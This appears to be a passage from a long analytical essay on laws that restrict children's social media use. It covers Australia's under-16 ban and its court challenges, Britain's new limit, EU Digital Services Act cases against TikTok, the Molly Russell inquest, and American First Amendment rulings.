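A service is a restricted platform if one of its significant purposes is to let users interact socially, and if users can link to one another and post material. The government lists ten: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging, online gaming, health and education services are not restricted.

Fraser and Griffiths, in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, the parliamentary library's briefing on the bill, note that it does not specify any technology for checking age. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, writes the guidelines on what counts as "reasonable steps". Privacy rules limit how platforms can check age. The Senate committee backed the bill but opposed making users hand over passports or digital identity documents, according to NDTV's *Australia's social media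 ban gets support from Senate committee*. Platforms may not insist on government identification, so they rely heavily on stated ages, selfies and guesses from behavior.

The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. In its explanatory memorandum, the government justified the amount by comparing it with the maximum penalties in consumer and privacy law, and with those in Ireland, the European Union and Britain, according to *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Bill* (2024), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The government has since doubled the maximum to A$99 million, according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026), but other news reports that week still gave the old figure.

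The Act targets accounts because the government thinks the harm comes with having one. According to the memorandum, the bill would reduce risks from features that mostly depend on being logged in, such as persistent notifications. A 14-year-old can still watch many videos without an account, so the Act is milder than the word "ban" suggests, and much of the content Rowland complained about is still easy to reach.

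### What happened after December 2025

Platforms had closed 5 million accounts in Australia, a country of 28 million people, by July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). Surveys of children are a better guide to the ban's effect than this count, because one child may have held accounts on several platforms, and a child whose account closes can open another.

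The eSafety Commissioner is running a long-term evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its lead academic partner. It uses surveys of children and parents from before and after the law took effect, and is due to continue for at least two years. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent in November and December 2025 to 42.1 percent of the 803 children surveyed in March and April 2026, but that 81.5 percent had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account. The Act also requires a separate, independent review.

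Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban for under-16s took effect and again three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19 percent had used a fake account, 9 to 29 percent had used someone else's, and up to 11 percent had tried a private browser. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

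That last comparison makes the law look slightly more effective than the headline did. Use rose among the older teenagers, to whom the law did not apply, and might also have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds without it. In that case, the law reduced use by more than the small fall suggests. But this is weak evidence, because older teenagers differ from younger ones in many ways and the sample is small.

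ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that, according to the government's own figures from March, seven in ten underage children had kept accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. That figure probably covers only children who had accounts before December, which would explain why it is higher than the eSafety survey's 42.1 percent, a share of all children surveyed.

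None of these numbers measures mental health, and it may be a long time before any useful number does. The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If every child who lost an account gave up social media entirely, and their depression fell by 0.22 standard deviations (SD), the effect estimated in the largest recent meta-analysis, the average improvement across all children would be about 0.02 SD. With 803 children in each survey, the margin of error on a change in average mood is roughly 0.05 to 0.1 SD, so the surveys could not detect the benefit even on these generous assumptions. If the evaluation reports no change in well-being next year, that would not show that social media was harmless.

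The government has treated the disappointing results as a failure of enforcement. When a study in July found most teenagers still on social media, officials compared the law with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a fair reply to the objection that evasion makes a law pointless, but it doesn't answer the objection that the evidence of harm is weak, because nobody seriously disputes that alcohol harms children.

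The government doubled the fine, gave the eSafety Commissioner greater powers to obtain information, and said it was preparing to sue some of the biggest platforms. In August a Senate committee recommended passing the enforcement bill without amendment. The Nightly's *Australia social media ban* reports that the committee wrote that the bill's purpose was "not to revisit the underlying policy".

### The High Court challenges

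Two challengers have asked the High Court of Australia to strike down the law. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, filed its case in November 2025 with two 15-year-olds, who later withdrew because they might have had to pay legal costs. Reddit filed its case the following month. The court heard both cases on 3 and 4 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December.

Australia has no bill of rights like the American one, but the High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. A law that burdens this freedom is valid only if it has a legitimate purpose and is proportionate to it. Among other things, the judges ask whether an obvious alternative would serve the purpose equally well while burdening the freedom less. LSJ's *Recapping 2025*, a lawyers' journal's review of recent cases, concludes that a law is at risk if it goes further than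 its purpose requires and such an alternative is available.

The government admits the burden but defends the law as proportionate, MLex reports. One of its lawyers, Stephen Lloyd, called the burden "indirect in nature and modest in extent". Another, Joanna Davidson, listed risks from the platforms' design features: addictive use, lost sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, worse disordered eating and more intense ADHD symptoms. There is so little research on individual features that the government would struggle badly if the judges demanded proof that each feature causes each harm.

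The judges may not demand proof of harm. Both challenges are special cases, in which the parties put agreed facts and legal questions to the judges instead of holding a trial with competing experts. The government also describes risks rather than established effects. The parties will probably argue more about alternatives to the age limit than about effect sizes.

Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, accepted the goal of reducing harm but called the law "inept" because it names no specific measure for keeping minors out and doesn't cover other places where bullying happens, such as gaming sites. He said that if the government is worried about particular features, it should regulate those features. Reddit also argues that it doesn't belong on the list because it doesn't rely on networks of friends. In *Reddit says it's not a social media platform*, law professor Beck (2025) expects the court to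 reject that argument.

Most of the teenagers covered by the age limit are still on the platforms, which weakens Herzfeld's claim of a "very profound restriction on political debate". The government says the burden is modest, partly because so much remains visible without an account, but that also suggests the protection is modest.

### Britain commissioned research, then decided

Britain started more slowly than Australia and examined the evidence more carefully. In late 2024 the government commissioned a team led by Amy Orben, by then at Cambridge, to review what research could establish about the causal effects of smartphones and social media on children, and to identify which new studies would establish more. Orben was a natural choice, but she was also known to be skeptical of the case against social media.

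Orben and Dan Lewer, a health researcher in Bradford, then set up a kind of experiment the field lacks, a trial designed for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 at ten Bradford secondary schools. An app on the treated pupils' phones limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight. The researchers assign whole year groups at random, so a pupil's classmates cut back at the same time. This deals with the biggest weakness of the adult trials, in which one person logs off while everyone else stays online. It also comes closer to what an age limit is supposed to do. The first results are due in 2027.

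On 21 January 2026 the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 to add an under-16 limit to a bill on children's welfare and schools. The government opposed the amendment but promised a consultation, which ran from March to May and covered a minimum age, curfews and limits on addictive features. In March the House of Commons rejected the Lords' amendment by 307 to 173. The government instead asked for powers to impose restrictions by regulation, which would let ministers choose a policy after the consultation without having to pass another act.

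The British government chose a limit of 16. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), a press release of 7 December, announces that from 26 May 2027 platforms will have to use "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Ofcom, which already enforces the Online Safety Act, will publish the list of services covered in May. The government expects it to include nine of Australia's ten platforms (all except Kick), plus Discord and Pinterest.

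British ministers define the covered services differently from Australia's parliament. A service is covered if users can view other users' content and it has an infinite feed. It is also covered if it combines a prominent way to interact with persuasive features, such as visible likes, disappearing stories or algorithms that recommend content. Herzfeld argued in Canberra that Australia should regulate features. Britain does this only in part, because it uses features to select the services but then closes children's accounts. In principle, a company could escape the ban by removing the features. That would give it a reason to redesign, which the Australian academics said a ban would take away. But it is doubtful that any large platform would give up its feed to keep its British 14-year-olds.

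The government also plans regulations by May that would restrict livestreaming by under-16s and their contact with strangers on every service that offers either, unless ministers are satisfied that the service can manage the risk. In its press release, the government puts "the onus on industry to make the case that their service is safe", so companies bear the burden of proof for these features, in line with Murthy's comparison of social media with medicines. For 16- and 17-year-olds, overnight curfews will be on and autoplay off by default, but they will be able to change both settings.

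The commissioned research does not seem to have changed the decision. The Cambridge team described the gaps in the evidence, but the trial meant to fill one of them will produce results only after the government has committed itself, and perhaps after the limit takes effect. When they announced the limit, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, spoke of predators, pressure, endless content and parents' peace of mind, but neither mentioned a study. The research may have influenced details such as the curfews, although the announcement gives no sign of it.

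Other governments acted before Australia had results. By June 2026 France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey were advancing similar laws, according to Xinhua, and AsiaOne also lists Malaysia. Several American states have passed age-verification laws, which are much harder to defend in court. Courtney Barnes, who led the Newcastle study, said other countries were watching Australia closely. They apparently gave more weight to the politics than to the data, since the first surveys showed most children still online.

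### Does the precautionary argument work?

Supporters of these laws can admit that the evidence of harm is inconclusive and still argue that serious harm is possible, that waiting for proof would be damaging, that an age limit has few drawbacks or can at least be reversed, and that it would reduce the harm. Their argument requires all four claims to be true, and some are stronger than others.

Few people would deny that social media could seriously harm at least a minority of teenagers. But an age limit could also do serious harm, for example to a gay teenager in a small town who loses the only people he can talk to. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution, taken literally, forbids both acting and not acting. Pointing to possible harm on one side is therefore not enough, and legislators have to judge which harm is more likely and more serious.

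If legislators wait for better evidence, some children will turn 16 before a limit can protect them. A child who was 12 when Rowland introduced her bill will be 16 in 2028. Companies can also exploit a demand for proof by always asking for another study. But how much waiting matters depends on how long it would last. Australia had no large trial of teenagers coming. Britain had one due in 2027, the same year its ministers chose for the limit to start, so they could have made the limit conditional on the results with only a short delay. The best defense of not doing so is that one trial would probably not have settled much. The Bradford app allows an hour a day, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about the effects of having no account at all.

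The loss of benefits and privacy weakens the claim that the measure has few drawbacks. Defenders reply that teenagers can still message each other and that Australians can still watch videos without logging in. This addresses much of the worry about teenagers losing touch with school friends, but less of the worry about those whose friends are people they met online. Britain's planned regulations would restrict viewing without an account by stopping platforms from offering infinite feeds to people who don't have one.

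The age limit also reduces users' privacy, because a platform cannot identify children without checking adults too. Pocock wanted the government to commit to every recommendation of a review of the Privacy Act before the limit took effect. Parliament's limits on identity documents protect users but leave platforms with weaker checks, and iTnews' *Australia's teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* (2026) reports a study that found those checks inadequate. A country will probably struggle to combine strict enforcement with light data collection.

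The age limits are also harder to reverse in practice than on paper. Ministers can revoke British regulations more easily than parliament can repeal an act, and Australia's Act provides for a review. But nobody can take back leaked identity data, and a popular law is hard to abandon. When the Australian law fell short, the government proposed higher fines, and the Senate committee declined to reopen the policy.

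Effectiveness is the weakest claim so far. In rough terms, a precaution is worth taking if

p × h × e > c

where p is the probability that the harm is real, h is its size if it is, e is the share of it that the measure prevents, and c is the cost of the measure. Australia's survey allows a crude guess at e. Account ownership fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, so about a fifth of the children with accounts no longer had one. If harm goes with accounts, e is about 0.2. A law that would be worth its cost at a 10 percent probability of harm if it worked perfectly would then need a probability of 50 percent.

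When children evade an age limit, some of the law's harms shrink along with its benefits. A girl who keeps her account, for example, does not lose her friends on it. But adults have to go through age checks whether or not children evade them. A badly enforced limit therefore provides little of its intended benefit and still causes most of the loss of privacy.

Poor enforcement also weakens the best argument for a law over parental rules. A parent who takes Instagram away from one girl may isolate her, and a law can avoid this only if most of her class leaves too. With four in five children still on the platforms, the few who obey may be as isolated as if their parents had acted alone. Supporters can fairly say that norms take years to shift and that the first months are a poor test. Luke Wolfenden, a co-author of the Newcastle study, expects a lot to depend on how consistently platforms enforce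 age checks.

The benefit could shrink further if children switch to other apps, as adults did in the 2020 election trial. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22 percent of Australian children were on Pinterest, which is not on Australia's list of restricted platforms, though that figure doesn't show how many moved there because of the law. The survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. There is little sign so far that children are moving in large numbers to something worse, but few have left the restricted platforms, so few have needed a replacement.

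## Duties to assess risk in the European Union and Britain

An age limit keeps children off a service but changes little about the service itself. European Union lawmakers and the British parliament had earlier let children stay and required companies to look for dangers in their services and reduce them. Britain has since decided to add an age limit as well. To enforce the duty to find and reduce dangers, a regulator has to prove that the company looked carelessly or did too little, but not that the service injured anyone.

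### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties itself.

Article 34 requires each company to identify, analyze and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The Act doesn't define the term, but it lists four areas to cover: illegal content; fundamental rights, including children's rights; elections and public security; and a mixed group that includes public health, minors and serious harm to physical or mental well-being. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, mentions interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Endless scroll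 can therefore count as a risk regardless of the videos it delivers, and nobody has to separate design from content as American plaintiffs do.

The company must cover "actual or foreseeable" negative effects. The Act does not specify how likely an effect must be to count as foreseeable, but under the recitals, companies should weigh its severity against its probability and consider how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new feature gives serious sleep problems to one in 100 of its 5 million teenage users. A jury that shared this estimate would find for the company, because the feature is probably harmless. A risk assessor would calculate an expected 10,000 cases (5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2) and ask what the company could do about them.

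Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before they launch any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. According to the recitals, the assessment should draw on the "best available information and scientific insights". Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request.

Under Article 35, the company must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, adjust its recommendation algorithm or add parental controls. It must also consider how a measure would affect users' rights, especially freedom of expression, so it cannot lawfully deal with the risks by removing everything that might upset a teenager.

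The company pays an independent auditor to grade its compliance each year as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the grade is anything less than positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. Whatever the grade, it must publish its risk assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential material.

Article 40 gives the Commission access to company data and lets it demand an explanation of how an algorithm works. Academic researchers can also apply for data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to make their results available to the public for free. The maximum fine for breaching the Act is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

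### TikTok's rewards and its endless feed

The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two months later, the company launched TikTok Lite, a second version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the Act required before the launch. The Commission opened a second case on 22 April and warned that it might suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August promised never to bring it back to the EU. The Commission made the promise binding and closed the case, 105 days after opening it.

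No one had had time to study how the rewards affected users, and the Commission said only that they "may stimulate addictive behaviour". Within days, however, the Commission could show that a required document was missing. TikTok gave up the program without any finding that it had harmed users.

The main case has taken much longer, because TikTok had written assessments and the Commission had to show what was wrong with them. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations breached the Act. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes users who keep scrolling on "autopilot" because the app constantly rewards them with something new. According to scientific research, it says, this "may lead to compulsive behaviour" and weaken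 self-control. The announcement names no studies, but it refers to an extensive review of the research, interviews with experts on behavioral addiction, and TikTok's own assessments, internal data and answers to questions.

The Commission's strongest allegation seems to be that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. If TikTok ignored those figures when it assessed compulsive use, the Commission can fault the assessment without knowing whether scrolling at night causes depression.

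The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards by their effect on use. It thought that users could dismiss the screen-time prompts too easily, and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. Effects on use are much easier to test than effects on mental health. TikTok could find out in a few weeks whether a reminder makes people put down their phones, but researchers have argued for years about whether doing so improves anyone's mental health. The Commission's case is therefore strong only if compulsive use is itself a harm, as the recital on behavioral addictions suggests, or reliably leads to one.

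The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommendation system. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Euronews, 2026).

The Commission issued further findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" in November. In a rabbit hole, the For You feed reacts to a user's interest in, say, weight loss or sadness by recommending more of the same. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments, but that investigators thought it had not analyzed them properly or set appropriate safeguards. In *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*,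 Chan (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop choosing videos based on viewing time and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" too.

Under the Act, failing to look for problems is itself a breach, and TikTok got into trouble over TikTok Lite because it had not looked. Otherwise, a company might conclude from the November case against TikTok that it is safer not to look, since the problems TikTok had identified became part of that case. The duty to look is a real advantage over a system in which a company has to worry only about lawsuits.

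All three sets of findings were still preliminary in November 2026, and the Commission appears not to have issued a final decision or fine by early December. TikTok may inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision.

In July 2026 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta over infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram. The findings do not yet oblige Meta to change anything, so the headline of Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) overstates them. The Meta case shows that the Commission can use general research on a feature against more than one company, but it cannot reuse TikTok's figures on night-time use against Meta, because Article 34 requires an assessment specific to each service.

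### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The death of Molly Russell did much to shape the debate in Britain. Molly, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died on 21 November 2017 after looking at large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. In September 2022 Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for North London, held an inquest, an inquiry into who has died and when, where and how.

Walker had an unusually full record of what Molly saw. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A child psychiatrist who reviewed the material told the inquest that it would certainly have affected her. A Meta executive, Elizabeth Lagone, said she believed posts the family considered harmful had been safe for Molly to see, while Pinterest's Judson Hoffman admitted that his site was "not safe" when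 she used it, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*.

On 30 September Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict* quotes his finding that the material "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". Walker also found that algorithms on Instagram and Pinterest had supplied some of it without her asking. PA News' *Molly Russell inquest* reproduces his remarks, in which he described depression as common at her age and said that hers had worsened into a depressive illness. He did not find that social media had made her depressed in the first place.

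Coroners in England and Wales decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, the British name for the preponderance standard. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in the Maughan case in 2020 that this standard applies even to a conclusion of suicide. To find that something caused a death, a coroner must conclude that it probably made a more than minimal, negligible or trivial contribution. This test is very close to California's substantial-factor test, so Walker's finding resembles what a Los Angeles jury would have to find on causation.

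Walker reached his conclusion without epidemiology, relying on the posts, their timing, the girl's existing illness and a psychiatrist's opinion. The English High Court held in the Chidlow case in 2019 that group statistics alone cannot establish why one person died. Walker's evidence of specific causation was detailed, but it supports his conclusion only if such posts can make a depressed 14-year-old worse. That is plausible, and much easier to accept for posts that glorify self-harm than for social media in general. Still, nobody could know what would have happened if she had never seen the posts.

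The conclusion did not make Meta or Pinterest liable. An inquest has no claimant or defendant, and the coroner does not decide whether a company owed the dead person a duty of care or broke one. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 forbids a coroner from wording a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. Someone who wants damages has to sue, and the defendant can then contest every part of the claim.

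A coroner can send a report on preventing future deaths, which the recipients must answer but need not obey. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists the recipients of Walker's report as Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government department responsible for digital policy, all of which replied. According to *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) by Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, Walker recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and legislation to protect children from harmful content. A bill to do this was already before parliament and became the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

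### How Ofcom treats evidence of harm

Under the Online Safety Act, a service that children are likely to use must carry out a children's risk assessment. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its guidance in April 2025, and existing services had until late July to finish their first assessment. For each kind of harmful content, the company considers how likely children of different ages are to encounter it and how badly it could affect them, then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. It must then adopt measures that match the risk, record what it did and keep the assessment up to date. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

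Parliament has already decided that many kinds of content harm children. The Act lists pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders as the most serious kinds, followed by bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts and several others. Ofcom therefore does not have to prove that any of these harms children, and a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the studies conflict.

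The evidence matters more for content that parliament did not name. The duties also cover such content if it presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". Ofcom decided that two kinds meet this test: content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair, and content that shames people for their bodies. The test requires a material risk but does not require proof that the harm has happened, so evidence that would fail in a damages claim can be enough.

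Ofcom collects its evidence in a register of risks. It judges each source by its method, the robustness of its sample and analysis, its ethics, its independence and whether the findings support the conclusions. Interviews with children, surveys and charities' reports can therefore count alongside academic studies, because Ofcom doesn't use a fixed ranking with randomized trials at the top, as medical reviewers often do. This approach is reasonable for finding out what children encounter and how, but much weaker for establishing how it affects them. For example, an interviewer can learn that a girl's feed filled with diet videos, but not whether she would have developed an eating disorder without them.

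Ofcom also tells companies what evidence to use. Every service must consider core evidence, such as complaints, data about its users and Ofcom's register. Larger or riskier services should add more demanding kinds, such as product tests, commissioned research or advice from outside experts. A small forum therefore doesn't have to run a trial. A company that already runs experiments on its feed every day would struggle to claim that it has no data.

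In Britain, a children's risk assessment must cover features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay, which the Act gives as an example, but the harm it must assess is harm from content. If a boy loses sleep because he cannot stop watching harmless football clips, the EU's Article 34 easily covers that harm, but the British duty probably does not.

The duty fits Molly Russell's case closely. Under Ofcom's codes of practice, services whose feeds pose a significant risk should keep suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendations. A company that follows the codes counts as having complied with the duty, even if a child is later harmed.

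### Do regulators avoid the causal question?

These laws arguably reward regulators for pursuing whatever is easiest to prove. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Ofcom's early fines under the Online Safety Act penalised the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information and a pornography company for inadequate age checks. None of these decisions required the regulator to decide whether social media damages mental health, so a regulator could collect such fines for years without learning whether children were any better off.

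The usual reply is that risk regulation has never required proof of past injury. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk from legionella bacteria in its cooling towers. The judges held that the possibility of danger was enough, rejecting the museum's argument that prosecutors had to show the bacteria had escaped into air that people could inhale. Food inspectors apply the same principle when they close dirty kitchens before anyone falls ill.

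This reply is right about the law, but the comparison with the museum's case is weaker than it looks. Nobody doubted that legionella causes a deadly pneumonia, and the only uncertainty was whether anyone would breathe it in. Millions of teenagers are known to be exposed to infinite scroll, but general causation, meaning whether such exposure can make them ill, is still in dispute.

A better precedent is Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), in which an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although nobody had proved that feeding it to animals made human infections harder to treat. The judges held that EU institutions need not wait for conclusive evidence, but may not act on "mere conjecture" and must have adequate scientific support for believing the risk exists. The research on compulsive use probably meets that standard, although it offers little evidence about individual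 features.

The size of the harm will matter again when the Commission chooses a remedy, because measures under Article 35 have to be proportionate. Weak evidence can justify a better assessment or a break reminder that users can't dismiss with one tap. Removing infinite scroll for every adult in Europe is harder to justify if the average effect on well-being is close to zero. The Commission could answer that it is protecting a vulnerable minority, but it would then have to explain why a measure aimed at that minority would not be enough. If TikTok challenges a final decision in court, it will probably argue strongly that the remedy is disproportionate.

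Critics on the other side worry that companies can satisfy the duties on paper. The company writes the assessment, chooses the measures and pays the auditor, and the Act provides very few benchmarks for judging the result. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, an academic article, says such assessments are unfamiliar to companies, researchers and regulators. But it also describes the Act as creating a "virtuous loop", in which the first assessments may be poor, but publishing them lets outsiders find the gaps, and companies have to do better the following year.

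The first results are mixed. The TikTok findings show that the Commission will check whether the safety tools a company lists actually work. But the companies' first assessments date from 2023, and three years later the Commission had not reached a final decision on addictive design. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, summarized the risks in its first report. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes that report for covering only risks that have already occurred, although the Act also covers foreseeable ones. It also finds no clear link between the report's claims and its sources, so readers cannot tell which findings come from research and which from the companies.

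Giving researchers access to platforms' data could do more than another round of reports. Platforms constantly test new features on randomly chosen users. If researchers could combine the results with surveys of users' health, they might begin to fill the gap in the evidence on design. Companies have reasons to resist, some of them legitimate, such as privacy and trade secrets. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) notes that the Commission has also been pursuing TikTok over researchers' access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made even public data too hard for researchers to obtain.

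## American state laws and the First Amendment

The European Commission can act against endless scroll because it may harm children, but an American state that passes a law for the same reason usually has to defend it in federal court. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, brings most of the suits. By mid-2026 it and its allies had challenged social media laws in more than a dozen states, and trial judges had blocked most of those laws at least in part. The judges rely heavily on a 2011 case about video games.

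### Violent video games

In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. The law seemed to have scientific support. In 2000, leading American medical associations had declared that "well over 1000 studies" pointed "overwhelmingly to a causal connection" between media violence and aggressive behavior in some children. There was less research on games, and California relied mainly on the work of the psychologist Craig Anderson. In a typical experiment on violent games, students played a violent or a nonviolent game and then chose how loud a blast of noise to give an opponent.

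The Supreme Court struck down California's video game law by seven votes to two in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that games are speech and that a state has no general power to "restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*). Because the law singled out games for their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which required California to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

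California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that it did not have to because legislators may draw reasonable predictions from conflicting studies. The Court had allowed this in Turner Broadcasting, a case about cable television. Scalia replied that Turner involved intermediate scrutiny, and that under strict scrutiny the state "bears the risk of uncertainty".

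Strict scrutiny sets no numerical threshold of proof, but it demands more certainty than an ordinary civil suit. Suppose a judge reads every study and concludes that there is a 60 percent chance that violent games make some children more violent. That would establish general causation in a civil suit, but it would probably not be enough to uphold California's law, because the state bears the risk of the remaining uncertainty.

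Scalia also criticized the studies, writing that nearly all of them showed only correlation, that most had admitted flaws, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media. Anderson himself had testified that children showed similar effects after watching Bugs Bunny cartoons. Scalia was a little unfair about correlation, since the noise-blast experiments assigned games at random. A better objection is that the loudness of a blast in a laboratory is a poor measure of violence.

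The comparison with cartoons led to a second objection. California restricted violent games but not other violent media, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle buy a game for a child. The law was therefore poorly suited to its purpose even if the harm was real. States defending social media laws have to answer both objections, and they have often found the second harder to answer.

Justice Stephen Breyer applied strict scrutiny too, but he would have upheld the law. He listed a great many studies and concluded that "extremely violent games can harm children", according to EBSCO, which also quotes his description of the law as a "modest restriction". Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which scientists were right. He would have deferred to the legislature because professional bodies that did have the expertise saw a significant risk. Sacks, Bushman and Anderson, in *Do Violent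 Video Games Harm Children*, had compared the scientists on each side while the case was pending. That comparison is important if judges defer to experts, as Breyer wanted, but much less so if the state loses whenever the experts disagree. (Anderson, whose own research was at issue, was hardly a neutral judge of it.)

The other dissenter, Justice Clarence Thomas, did not weigh the research. He argued that freedom of speech, as the founders understood it, did not include a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

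### Age checks for pornography

Fourteen years later, Thomas wrote the majority opinion in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025). Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the requirement 6–3.

Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, so an age check does not violate minors' rights. Adults have a right to see much of this material, he reasoned, but no right to avoid proving their age, and the check burdens them only incidentally. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and the law passed. Texas did not have to produce studies showing that pornography damages teenagers, because the Court has accepted states' interest in shielding children from it since the 1960s. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she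 thought the Texas law might pass that too.

States now cite Paxton in defense of their social media laws, but the first step of its reasoning is hard to apply to them. Under Brown, a 14-year-old has a right to see most of what Instagram shows her. A state can still argue that an age check is a modest burden, and that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny if the law doesn't depend on what people post.

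Lower courts have not agreed on how far Brown and Paxton reach. Judges in a Florida case were divided over the scope of both, according to AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*. In Louisiana, a federal judge noted that even Paxton would require intermediate scrutiny and found that the state's law failed that test too. In June 2026, a judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age checks and parental-consent rule but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

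The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether a social media age limit is constitutional. In July 2026 it refused to suspend enforcement of a Texas law that requires app stores to get parental consent before minors download apps. This was not a final ruling on the law, though Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* makes it sound like one.

### Arkansas and Louisiana: is the harm missing, or the remedy?

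Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act, passed in 2023, required covered platforms to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. In March 2025, Judge Timothy Brooks applied strict scrutiny and permanently blocked the law (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

Brooks wrote that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors", but he found "no evidence that the Act will be effective" at protecting them. Arkansas needed evidence that asking for a parent's consent once, when the account is opened, makes a child safer afterward. Hardly anyone has studied that, and better research on depression would not have provided the missing evidence. The state appealed to the Eighth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled.

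Arkansas tried again with Act 901, which banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have harmful effects. Despite this harm requirement, a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, finding that it probably prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

On the same day, the judge in Louisiana found that the state had "not established a causal relationship" between social media use and harm to minors' health, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Courts Enjoin Internet Censorship Laws in Louisana and Arkansas*. Brooks had made no such finding. The Louisiana judge added that the law would fail even if the state had shown causation, because it covered both too much and too little, and because parents already had ways to control their children's accounts.

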